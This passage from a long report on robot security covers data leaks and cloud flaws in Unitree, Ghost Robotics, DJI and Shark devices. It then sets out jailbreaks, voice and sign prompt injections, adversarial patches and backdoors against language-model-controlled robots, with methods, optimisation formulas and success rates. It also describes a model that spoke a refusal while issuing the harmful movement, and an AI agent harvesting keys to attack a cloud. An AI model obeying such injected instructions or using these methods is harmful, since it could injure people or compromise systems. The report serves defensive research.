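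The sources also give different figures for the bounty. Laflamme's timeline lists $5,000 on 6 August: $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the file-upload attack. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives $6,700 for the work as a whole. Both may be right if Unitree paid more after August, but only the $5,000 is dated and itemised.

Unitree handled this report far better than the one in 2025. Makris had complained of months without progress and then silence, whereas Laflamme called his cooperation with the company close to ideal.

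### What the G1 sends to its maker

A robot can also send out what it records without a break-in, through connections its maker built into it. Alias Robotics examined these connections on a G1 in September 2025 and described them in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, a long audit by Mayoral-Vilches, and in the shorter paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre.

The G1 connected to two of Unitree's servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected whenever it lost the link. The traffic was encrypted, so Alias captured the data on the robot just before encryption. During a ten-minute session on 9 September, Alias recorded status messages of about 4.5 kilobytes, sent every 300 seconds. They contained battery voltages and temperatures, the robot's orientation, the state of every joint, a list of running programs and the processor load. Mayoral-Vilches found no consent screen, notice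 or way to opt out.

The evidence that the robot transmits sound and video is much weaker. The audit's summary lists both among the data the robot sends, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues admit in the shorter paper that their limited inspection could not confirm this. They did find the means to send both, since the microphones continuously feed an audio channel inside the robot and the software includes a library for streaming video to the cloud.

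The audit's own figures count against live video on the connections it measured. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, which is

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second.

Ordinary compressed speech needs several times as much data, and even a poor video call needs a hundred times as much. The audit also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the same connection, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes. The higher figure may be the speed of short bursts.

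Some of this traffic could still be sound. Three status messages total less than 14,000 bytes, so most of the measured traffic remains unexplained, and a short recording would fit within it. The robot's chat service also had a separate connection to another server, which could carry transcripts of conversations. The software did not verify the server's identity on that connection, which makes a man-in-the-middle attack possible.

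Some later accounts go beyond what Alias could confirm. IEEE Spectrum wrote that the data might include sound and images, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, says Alias reported that recorded audio was sent to remote servers.

There is better evidence that the G1 is exposed to eavesdropping over the local network. The robot publishes its camera images, sound and laser scans on its internal DDS network without encryption, so anyone on the same part of the local network can intercept them without using Unitree's cloud or having root access.

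According to Pandaily, Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only after the user authorises it. Once connected, they send basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's region. Unitree says it does not collect private data without consent, and it promised to improve how it manages permissions.

The captured messages fit the description of health status, though they were more detailed than "basic" suggests. The two sides still disagree about consent, perhaps because Unitree treats connecting the robot to Wi-Fi as authorising the transfer. They also disagree about where the servers are. The audit places them in China, but the robot's settings contain one address for China and another for the rest of the world. This fits Unitree's account of regional servers, although an address's name doesn't prove where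 its server is located.

Mayoral-Vilches also argues that the way the robot reconnects automatically, restarts programs that a user stops and encrypts its settings suggests that it was designed to collect data covertly. He compares owning it to installing a foreign intelligence platform. All three features also have ordinary purposes. A robot should recover when a program crashes, it needs a connection to receive updates, and companies encrypt settings to protect their designs. The same audit praises that encryption and rates the G1's security B+. The capture is good evidence that the robot sent data, and the missing notice is a fair complaint, but neither shows why Unitree built the system this way.

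Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the audit's conclusion that AI-driven defence is indispensable, because it develops security software of that kind for robots. This is a reason to discount the audit's rhetoric more than its measurements, which anyone with a G1 and the right skills can repeat. Unitree's intent matters less than it might seem when deciding whether to allow a G1 into a confidential meeting. The robot has microphones, a camera and an update channel, so Unitree, or someone who had broken into its servers, could later change what it sends.

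### A robot as a base for attacks on networks

Alias also tested whether an attacker could use the G1 to reach other systems. A robot on an office network is already behind the firewall, and it holds credentials that its maker's servers accept. Alias installed its AI agent, CAI, on the G1's onboard computer and directed it at Unitree's cloud.

CAI listed the robot's connections, found private keys that any program on the robot could read, and planned possible attacks, but it did not break in. Unitree's message server refused a connection without credentials, and another server dropped the agent's connection. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI prepared logins with the certificates it had found, but the researchers held the logins back for ethical reasons.

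The exercise shows that a G1 has enough computing power to run an attacking agent and stores credentials that might help one. This falls short of the audit's claim that it proves humanoids are weapons awaiting activation. A laptop on the same network could do the scanning equally well, but the robot also has a trusted connection to Unitree and probably isn't monitored for intrusions. The agent's failure to get further in September 2025 is little reassurance, because AI models have since become far better at finding flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known bugs in a set of programs when given only the code and no hints.

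### The Vision 60 and the open control page

Like Unitree, the American company Ghost Robotics has trusted everyone on a robot's network. It makes the Vision 60, a robot dog that US and allied armed forces use for reconnaissance and guarding perimeters. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, INCIBE had already published several serious flaws in the Vision 60 in October 2025.

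A newer INCIBE advisory, described by Modern Robotics & A.I., lists three more high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. The most direct is a control page with no login. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could use it to watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors or trigger its emergency stop.

The other two concern the human operator. With a modified app, an attacker could join a live session without the operator noticing. An attacker in a man-in-the-middle position on the local network could cut the operator off and prevent them from taking back manual control, which is the remedy an operator would naturally turn to.

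All three attacks require access to a local network, so a distant attacker could not use them directly. But a guard robot works near the people it is supposed to keep out, and they may be close enough to reach that network. INCIBE's advisory reports no fix.

### Vacuum cleaners and cloud permissions

The Bluetooth and Wi-Fi attacks work only on nearby machines, but a mistake in cloud permissions can expose machines in homes the attacker could never find. The largest examples involve robot vacuums, many of which have a camera and store a map of the house.

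In February 2026 The Verge reported on Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. When he connected to DJI's servers with the credentials for his own machine, he received messages from about 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. DJI's MQTT service had checked that he was a legitimate customer but not which machines he was entitled to reach. Unitree's cloud had the same confusion of authentication with authorisation. The figure of 7,000 counts vacuums that were visible to him and apparently open to his commands, not homes he looked into. DJI closed the gap that month.

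The Shark case was larger. Each connected Shark vacuum holds its own digital certificate, a file that proves its identity to the cloud service. Unitree's robots, by contrast, shared a Bluetooth key in 2025. But Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found the Shark certificates carried far too many permissions. An attacker with the certificate from just one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its servers.

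Tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to take control of the other. On models with the necessary hardware, this access included live camera images, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Someone nearby could use the password to join the home network, where the owner's other devices are.

He also monitored a single cloud region for a day, in which over 1.5 million different Shark devices showed up. Of these, roughly 674,000 gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. That figure is an estimate of how many devices an attacker could probably have reached, since such a reply suggests that a command would have worked but doesn't prove it. He is reported to have taken over only one vacuum, the second of his own, but others were also at risk because the permission that gave him access was not specific to that device.

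There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, which makes the vacuums, says it has completely addressed the problem, and tokay0 dates the fix to 20 July 2026. The company made the change in its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything.

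## Can spoken or written words make a robot do harm?

DJI and SharkNinja fixed their flaws by changing permissions on a server. A maker can't stop people from using words to misdirect a robot that way, because the robot is meant to act on what people say. An attacker who uses language may need no key, password or programming skill. The words can come through the channel the user gives commands through, or the robot's camera and microphone can pick them up from anyone nearby.

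### The first robot jailbreaks

In the earliest attacks, in 2024, the attacker gave the robot instructions through the same channel as its user. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and a third model scores the answer from one to ten for how fully it complies. The attacking model receives the score and writes another request, for up to ten rounds.

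This loop was already used on chatbots, under the name PAIR. On robots, PAIR's prompts tended to elicit information instead of movement, or code that called functions the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a list of the robot's real functions and uses a fourth model to check whether the robot could run the resulting code.

The researchers tried it on three systems, with seven harmful tasks for each and five attempts per task. They also tested plain requests and a very simple trick, which was to ask again after the model refused, requesting the same movements but leaving out the details that made them harmful.

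| System | What the attacker could access | What counted as success | Plain request | Details left out | RoboPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's open self-driving model | Everything, including the model's weights | A written plan for the dangerous manoeuvre | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | The model, its standing instructions and the system's design, but not the control software | The robot carried out the actions | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
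| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | The robot physically made the movement | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

For Dolphins, the tasks included hitting pedestrians on a crossing and driving off a bridge. The two robots' tasks were to find where a bomb would do the most damage, block an emergency exit, look for weapons, knock shelves onto a person, enter a forbidden zone, spy on a room, and walk or drive into someone.

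Scores on such a list, even perfect ones, measure how often a model accepted a purpose it should have rejected. They reveal much less about how well the robot could have achieved it. No car moved in the Dolphins test, and to "deliver a bomb", the Go2 only had to walk forward a metre and sit down, which is harmless unless there is a bomb on its back. The most worrying physical result came from a side experiment in which the researchers read code aloud to the Go2 and got it to switch off its own obstacle avoidance. It would then collide with anything in its path.

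The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) objects that jailbreaks of this kind require a lot of computing and considerable access to the target model. That may be true of the automated search, but the simple trick needed neither and worked on the Go2 in 34 of 35 attempts. Robey and colleagues also ask whether programs like theirs are necessary.

### A refusal that stops nothing

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, assumed attackers with even less access. They knew nothing about the system and could only speak to it, as any user might. The team wrote 277 harmful requests, ranging from injuring someone to sabotage, and tried three approaches. The first put the model into a fictional role, and the second insisted on a complete, structured answer. The third described the harmful act as a series of ordinary movements,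 so that a model that refused to poison a person might still agree to move the poison to the person's mouth.

Insisting on structure worked because the model gives such a robot its orders by filling in a form, with one field for the spoken reply and another for the movement. A loudspeaker plays the first field, while the control software reads only the second. When asked to attack someone with a knife, GPT-3.5 Turbo put an apology in the reply field and the knife movement in the other, so a person listening to the robot would have heard a refusal.

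One remedy is to compare the two fields and block the movement when they disagree. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on a small open model, where it cut the attack's success rate from 36% to 21%. It did almost nothing against harmful acts described as ordinary movements, because the model accepts those requests in both fields.

With GPT-4 Turbo, plain harmful requests produced the matching action 25% of the time, while the three attacks did so between 65% and 83% of the time. The researchers then used the same model to run two real robot arms, with 35 tests per attack. Plain requests succeeded about 23% of the time and the attacks about 69%.

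Jailbreaks copied from the internet succeeded 1% to 14% of the time, less often than plain requests. They sometimes got the model to accept a harmful request, but it then responded only in words, as if it were not controlling a robot. A jailbreak that works on a chatbot will therefore not necessarily make a robot do harm.

Compliance with plain requests also varied widely around the average. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 1% of the pornographic requests, 3% of those that invaded someone's privacy and 79% of those for sabotage. Much of the difference is probably because developers have long trained chatbots to refuse pornography, while breaking things in a room hardly ever comes up with a chatbot.

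### Have newer models closed the gap?

GPT-4o, the newest model in *BadRobot*, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4 Turbo, though the three jailbreak methods still succeeded against it between 45% and 54% of the time. When asked plainly to do harm with a robot arm, it complied 24% of the time, as often as GPT-4 Turbo did.

In tests by Sun and colleagues, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol was also cautious in chat but not when controlling a robot's arms. A high score on a chatbot jailbreak test is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe when it controls a robot.

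Some 2026 reports about tricked robots describe old experiments. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) writes that robots rejected direct commands to hurt people but complied when the request was framed as film dialogue. Barez also co-wrote *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a *Science Robotics* paper arguing that robots need layered safeguards that take account of the situation. According to Scheffler, writing for the University of Pennsylvania, that paper cites the film-script case from earlier research. The case closely matches the 2024 RoboPAIR tests and should not count as new evidence about current models.

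### The voice takeover in Shanghai

In autumn 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the Chinese security group Darknavy used a spoken command to take control of a Unitree humanoid in front of an audience at GEEKCON, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that the robot costs around 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and that the takeover exploited a flaw in its built-in AI agent. The hijacked robot then infected another over a short-range wireless link, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*.

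*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao at the Chaos Computer Club's annual congress in December 2025, described what appears to be the exploit behind both headlines. A single sentence, spoken or typed, jailbroke the language model on the robot, and from there the researchers went on to run their own code with root privileges. Both headlines credit the whole chain to one voice command, which is less exact than the researchers' own account.

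The language model can explain only part of this attack, because it only produces text. A sentence could lead to root access only if some program on the robot acted on the model's output without confining it, much as the Wi-Fi setup in UniPwn ran part of a password as a command. A refusal by the model would have blocked this route, and running its output in a restricted account would have given the attackers far less access even if the jailbreak succeeded.

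The rest of the chain didn't involve language. Qu and colleagues also broke in through Bluetooth, LoRa (a long-range, low-power radio link) and WebRTC, and they used a separate flaw in Unitree's cloud service to take over any G1 connected to the internet. At GEEKCON, the attack spread from one robot to the next by radio rather than speech, so it presumably relied on one of these conventional flaws.

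### The robot dog at Black Hat

In August 2026, a team called BT6 showed an attack it calls kinetic prompt injection at the Black Hat USA security conference. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports that BT6 used a Unitree Go2 robot dog with two versions of Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. The attackers' words reached the model only through the dog's standard camera and microphone. They stole no passwords and did not change the firmware.

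In one experiment, BT6 compared the robot dog's behaviour before, during and after people spoke near it. The microphone passed their phrases to the model as part of the situation, and the model could then select more aggressive behaviour. In another experiment, the camera read a QR code containing an order to find a person by their footwear, run up and jump, and the dog's behaviour changed markedly.

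BT6 sorts the failures by how they affect the operator's control. An outside instruction may make the robot move against its task or its safety rules. The attacker's material may replace the operator as the source of commands. Or the robot may still take commands from the operator but delay, ignore or reinterpret later ones because of earlier input. This last failure matters most for anyone who plans to step in when a robot misbehaves, because a spoken "stop" goes to the same model that the attacker has already influenced.

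The headline of Antipov's article describes the robot dog attacking a person. His experiments show that outside words changed its behaviour, but he reports no injury, number of trials or success rate. The demonstration shows that a recent model built for robots can fail in this way on real hardware, but not how often it would.

BT6 also examined the Go2's firmware. It contains a skill whose name refers to attacking people, although the name doesn't reveal what the skill does. A separate command turns off obstacle avoidance, as Robey and colleagues had found two years earlier. The team also reported ways to forge MQTT messages during wireless updates, see location data without permission, run code over the local network, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and get around earlier fixes. All of these would be dangerous even in a robot with no language model. In a robot that has one, an attacker could also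 use words to make the model turn off obstacle avoidance.

Words from a bystander can also make a robot stop. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, fed phrases of one to five tokens (words or parts of words) into a robot's audio channel. The phrases sounded like genuine safety warnings, so the model halted its task. The model responds to the warning as its developers intended, so this isn't a jailbreak. Steinberg and Gal tested four vision-language models with seven defences that consisted only of added instructions, and found that suppressing the attack involved a trade-off. A trade-off is to be expected, because a robot that ignores unexplained warnings will sooner or later ignore a real one.

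Laboratory studies have begun to measure how often these attacks succeed, which stage demonstrations can't do. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested injections through several sensory channels of a ROS 2 robot, with five language models and 100 runs of each variant.

### Signs that steer drones and cars

Written signs have an advantage over speech because an attacker can put one up and leave. The most detailed study of such signs is *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI" (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University.

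Holding up a written order often fails. In one driving scene, GPT-4o correctly kept the car still for pedestrians when a person held up a sign telling it to go. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the model gave the command to drive. They wanted a method that would find effective signs without relying on luck. Each sign also had to work across many views of a scene, because an attacker can't know exactly which picture the camera will take.

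The method has two stages. In the first, a language model proposes short phrases. A program pastes each phrase into a set of pictures, shows them to the target model and reports back how often the phrase worked, which helps the language model write better ones. This produces a list of about ten phrases. In the second stage, an optimiser searches for the best combination of phrase, lettering colour and, for some tasks, background colour. It tries a batch of random combinations, keeps the most successful, draws the next batch mostly from similar ones and repeats. Formally, it looks for the sign π that maximises

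Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ],

where Iᵢ is one of the pictures, g adds the sign to it, p is the robot's normal instruction, f is the target model and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket counts 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. A sign that works on 15 of 20 pictures therefore beats one that works on 12.

The attacker needs to be able to query the target model many times beforehand and to know the standing instructions that the robot's maker gave it, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. The instructions can be easy to get. Robey and colleagues obtained the Go2's just by asking for them repeatedly.

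Burbano and colleagues tested signs on three tasks in simulated or recorded scenes. In the first, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing, and the sign was on the dangerous one. In the second, a drone searched for a particular police car, and the sign was on a decoy. In the third, the model had to decide what a car should do at a crossing full of pedestrians, using real street photographs with the sign added digitally. The researchers also printed signs to test a small robot car in a university corridor. A second vehicle blocked its way, with the sign either on that vehicle or beside it.

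The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the first three tasks come from pictures that the optimiser had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5-8B, no sign | InternVL2.5-8B, with sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Search for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving at a crossing | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
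| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In the columns without a sign, InternVL, a small model with open weights, still gave the dangerous answer at the crossing in a third of cases, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made almost no errors without the sign. The researchers think it was more vulnerable to the sign because it reads text better. If so, progress in reading signs can make this attack easier. That need not happen, since Qwen3-VL-32B resisted written text far better than GPT-4o in Samarakoon and Muthugala's sorting task.

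Nearly all of these figures count decisions about single pictures. Even the robot car's rates come from photographs its camera took in different positions and lighting, so 88% is not the share of drives that ended in a crash. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* does report that the printed signs overrode the car's navigation. Only the simulated drone landing was tested in complete runs. The drone always chose the safe roof without a sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs with one, even as its height, viewing angle and light kept changing.

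Wording mattered more than appearance. In the search for the police car, signs with a poorly chosen phrase never worked on GPT-4o, whatever their colours, but a phrase from the list worked 87% of the time in plain black and white. Colour also mattered in the drone landing, where it raised success with GPT-4o from 26% to 73%. The team can't fully explain this. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving scene, which would help an attacker hide the instruction from people nearby who read only English.

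An attacker who knows the exact picture in advance can make a more effective sign, but only for that picture. Signs made for single views of the rooftops reached 84% on those views but 48% on new ones, compared with 71% for the general-purpose sign. Both target models are now old and neither was trained to resist such signs, so these percentages may be a poor guide to current systems.

### Why a model confuses labels with commands

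When the sign was on the vehicle ahead, GPT-4o accurately described the scene, including the obstacle and the sign's text, and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision. It then gave the sign too much weight and told the car to proceed, on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

The design of these models makes that mistake likely. A vision-language model converts both the picture and its instructions into the same kind of numbers, then passes them to a language model that continues the text. Nothing in the combined input reliably distinguishes the owner's orders from words painted on a wall. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will always do so.

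A developer also couldn't fix the problem by having the model ignore all text in a scene, because a delivery robot has to obey a sign that closes a corridor, and a car has to obey a road worker holding up a board. A fake board can carry the same words as a real one. The difference is who put it there and whether that person had the right to, and a photograph doesn't contain that information.

The signs in two of the three main *CHAI* tasks contained no commands. The drone landed on the wrong roof because a sign described that roof as safe, and the police search went wrong because a civilian car carried the name of a police force. Both signs could still mislead a model that perfectly separated commands from descriptions. The model would also need to check whether a label on a roof is good evidence about that roof.

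Burbano and colleagues consider whether a robot could accept instructions only from people it can identify. They think this could work in a household, where the robot knows its few users, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone, where a stranger may have something urgent to tell it. They suggest instead that the robot judge whether an instruction suits its situation and mission. That seems like the right goal, but the robot would make this judgment with the same kind of model that the sign misled.

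### Did the tests give the model too much power?

An engineer might reply that we can't learn much about well-built robots from any of this, because no competent designer would let a language model alone decide whether a car drives into an obstacle, or give it a command that switches off collision avoidance. Barez similarly argues that safety should not depend on the model being right. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical emergency brake.

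The objection is strong against several of these results. In the corridor, a simple distance sensor with the power to brake would have stopped the robot car regardless of the sign. Measuring the roof for debris would have given the drone evidence against the label. The root access in Shanghai was clearly a design failure. But Unitree sold the Go2 with its obstacle-avoidance command, so at least one widely used product did give its model this much power.

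Builders can reduce this risk by limiting the actions a model can use. When Boston Dynamics connected its robot dog Spot to Gemini Robotics, it gave the model only a few actions, which the model used through small scripts. The company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that the model could make Spot move between locations, take pictures, and identify, grasp and put down objects. The model could not change how Spot balances or control its motors directly.

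Limiting a robot to a short list of actions doesn't remove the danger, because people can do harm with actions that are normally harmless. The model controlling the Jackal in 2024 was similarly limited. It couldn't adjust the sensors or bypass the control software, but RoboPAIR still succeeded in all 35 attempts, since finding where a bomb would do the most harm takes only driving and looking. A robot that can only grasp objects and put them down can still place a can of compressed air on a burner, one of the tasks Sun and colleagues used. Barez makes the related point that pouring from a kettle takes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so limiting movements alone can't prevent one while allowing the other.

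The person misusing the robot may also be its rightful user. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and King's College London tested language models on everyday scenes in kitchens and in the homes of older people. The Robot Report says they based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports of abuse with technology, such as stalking with tracking tags and hidden cameras. Someone who wants to spy on a partner needs a robot that can move between rooms and take pictures. The robot can do that without touching anyone, so it would never trigger an exclusion zone or a brake. The same is true of a police drone that follows the wrong car.

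## Can objects or tampered training data control a robot's movements?

An attacker can control a robot's movements with a pattern that, unlike a sign or a spoken order, has no meaning. For example, a tablecloth's pattern can be computed to make a robot pick up a knife when its user asked for a carrot. An attacker can also plant the behaviour in the model before anyone installs it. Researchers have tested both approaches mainly on vision-language-action models (VLAs).

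### From pixels to movement

At each step, a VLA that controls a robot arm typically outputs seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open model that many of these studies attack, outputs each number as an action token. Its developers divided each number's range into small bins, and the model picks a bin much as a chatbot picks its next word. If a hand could move up to 10 mm either way and the model had 200 bins for that range, each bin would cover 0.1 mm. Another open model, π0, starts with random numbers and refines them into a chunk of continuous values that produces a smooth movement.

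Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter the movement, and can use this to improve a pattern little by little. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that minimises

Eₜ,ᵥ[ D( π(Iₜ,ᵥ ⊕ δ, l), aₜ* ) ].

Here Iₜ,ᵥ is the camera image at moment t from viewpoint v, and ⊕ δ means that the pattern appears in that image. The user's instruction l stays the same, π is the VLA, and aₜ* is the movement the attacker wants. D is the distance between that movement and the model's actual output, and E averages this distance over moments and viewpoints.

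An attacker who only wants the robot to fail sets aₜ* to the correct movement and maximises the distance instead. This is easier, because almost any large error will spoil a grasp.

### Patterns on objects and tabletops

A flat patch loses much of its effect when the camera moves or the object turns. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes a texture that covers the object the robot has to handle. It gives the most weight to moments such as the grasp, when an error is most likely to ruin the rest of the task. In simulation, changing the camera angle reduced the robot's failure rate from 100% to 67.4% with a flat patch, but the rate stayed above 80% with the textures.

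The team tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with 50 trials per task. The table shows how often each model failed.

| Model | Ordinary object | Random texture | Computed texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

The random textures did little harm, so an object's odd appearance alone does not explain the failures. The attack also worked on a physical Franka arm, which failed about 67% of the time with 3D-printed objects over 100 trials per task. Flat patches made the same arm fail 41% to 57% of the time, depending on their design and position.

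Chen and colleagues also computed textures meant to steer the gripper towards a different target. The models' movements stayed close to the ones the team had chosen, and failure rates rose slightly, to between 71.2% and 90.5%. Failure rates don't measure how often the gripper reached the wrong target, though, so the experiment is strong evidence that a texture can disrupt a robot but weaker evidence that it can control one.

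In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured control directly. They attacked VLAs that use chain-of-thought reasoning, which means the model produces an intermediate step before moving. Depending on the model, this step might be a written subtask, a box around the object to grasp or a path for the hand. Developers hope such steps will make robots more capable and easier to check.

The researchers first tested how much this reasoning matters by pairing the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The model GraspVLA completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. In two other models, MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the instruction and the reasoning had roughly equal influence.

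The researchers then computed patches that pushed both the reasoning and the movement towards the attacker's task, and counted a success only when the robot completed that task. In simulation, these patches succeeded in 75.8% of trials with GraspVLA, 48.1% with MolmoAct and 33.7% with InstructVLA. Patches that targeted only the movements succeeded in 0%, 9.7% and 6.8% of trials, respectively. The reasoning step, which should make a robot easier to check, therefore also made it easier to hijack. A monitor can still compare that step with the user's request.

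A user told a physical robot running GraspVLA to pick up a carrot, while an attacker tried to make it pick up a knife. A printed patch lying uncovered on the table corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only five. When the patch was used as a tablecloth with objects on top, the attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials. A version that looked more like an ordinary picture succeeded in 17, a difference too small to show that the disguise weakened the attack.

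An attack that works about a third of the time is serious if it makes a robot put a knife in the wrong place. But the attacker needed both the model's weights and measurements of how the camera viewed the table and reproduced the printed colours. All the tested attacks involved picking up or placing objects, which the models could already do, so the tests don't show that a patch can make a robot perform a movement it has never learned.

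### Making a robot freeze

As the researchers enlarged the patch in simulation, MolmoAct at first mostly obeyed the user, then almost stopped moving, and finally headed for the attacker's target. An attacker may also aim only to stop the robot, and *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes altered images that leave a robot unresponsive to its user's instructions.

To keep a robot still, an image has to work whatever the user says. The attack therefore looks for the image change δ that solves

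min over δ, max over l, of F( π(I ⊕ δ, l) ),

where F is low when the model's output leaves the robot still. The inner search finds the instructions most likely to get the robot moving again, and the outer search changes the image until even those have little effect. An operator who simply rephrased the order might therefore get no response.

*FreezeVLA* reports that the attack beat earlier methods on three VLAs and four sets of robot tasks, but only in simulation and with access to the models' weights. Because the attack acts on the VLA's output, a separate controller could still move a frozen arm out of the way. Without such a controller, a robot could block a corridor or hold a hot pan over someone's lap until a person intervened.

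### How a backdoor reaches a robot

An attacker who can't get near a robot may still be able to tamper with its training. Robot developers commonly download a pretrained VLA and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm doing the task correctly, often operated by a person. They may also add a small component that adapts a general model to one job. An attacker could poison the demonstrations, publish a tampered model or supply the small component.

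These datasets can be small. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 demonstrations per task, so poisoning 10% of them meant altering ten recordings, which one contractor who collects demonstrations could do.

Tampering further up the supply chain could affect many more robots. Li and colleagues note that many models share the same vision encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, which turn images into numbers, so a flaw in one encoder passes to every model built on it. In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues describe how a poisoned video generator could produce thousands of synthetic demonstrations and contaminate robots whose developers never handled the original tampered data. A robot might also store the result of an attack as legitimate experience and learn from it later. These routes are plausible, but the surveys don't measure how often they would work.

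A backdoored model passes ordinary tests because the attacker trains it to. In the simplest form, training minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) ] + E[ L(f(x ⊕ τ), y′) ],

where f is the model, x an ordinary input, y the correct output, τ the trigger and y′ the output the attacker wants. L measures the model's error. The left-hand term rewards normal behaviour on normal inputs, which are what most tests contain. A tester could try to guess the trigger, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers.

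### MuTRAP and the toy hand

In October 2026, a backdoor made news because it led a robot to attack a toy hand with a toy knife. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, had targeted a language model used for planning rather than a VLA.

The robots in this study send requests to a general-purpose language model on a server. Each robot adds a soft prompt, a short series of trained numbers that steers the model towards plans suited to a particular setting, such as a kitchen. The attacker either supplies poisoned examples for training the soft prompt or trains it directly. Neither method changes the language model, so inspecting that model alone would not reveal the attack.

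The team tested seven open models, from the old GPT2-Large to Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100% when the request contained a trigger word. Without one, the models almost never planned a harmful step.

These rates measure the share of the attacker's three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut the hand) that appeared in the plan. A plan with only two of the steps would score 67% even though it would injure nobody. This makes little difference at such high scores. Because an incomplete plan can score at most 67%, an average of 97.3% means that at least 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

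When no trigger was present, the attack barely changed Llama-2-7B's average success rate on six simulated household tasks, which was 68.8% before and 70.7% after. But its success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. An owner might notice changes like these but would have no reason to suspect that the model could produce a plan involving a knife.

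An attacker can also plant many triggers, in case someone discovers one. When the researchers gave a model ten triggers chosen by hand, unrelated words set off the backdoor 71.6% of the time. With ten triggers chosen by an optimiser, this fell to 2.5%. Testing could still reveal the backdoor at that rate, because a tester who added random words to 200 requests could expect about five harmful plans.

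The physical demonstration used a single arm on a wheeled base. When the researchers added a trigger word to a request to serve an apple, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand. This showed that a real robot could carry out the plan, but the researchers reported no success rate for the physical attack. Koetsier (2026) called the robot a humanoid in the headline of *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* and wrote that the attack had a near-100% success rate across various robot models, but that figure came from tests in which language models wrote plans.

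The attacker still has to get the trigger word into a request. Someone who can speak to the robot could try a jailbreak instead, but a backdoor needs only one odd word in an otherwise innocent sentence. An unsuspecting user might say the word, for example if the attacker had presented it as a product name.

A simple filter could reject a written plan to cut a hand. It would have more trouble with another plan that Al Nahian and colleagues planted, in which the robot puts a cat on a stove and switches the stove on, because nearly every step is harmless by itself.

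### A starting pose and a slow drift

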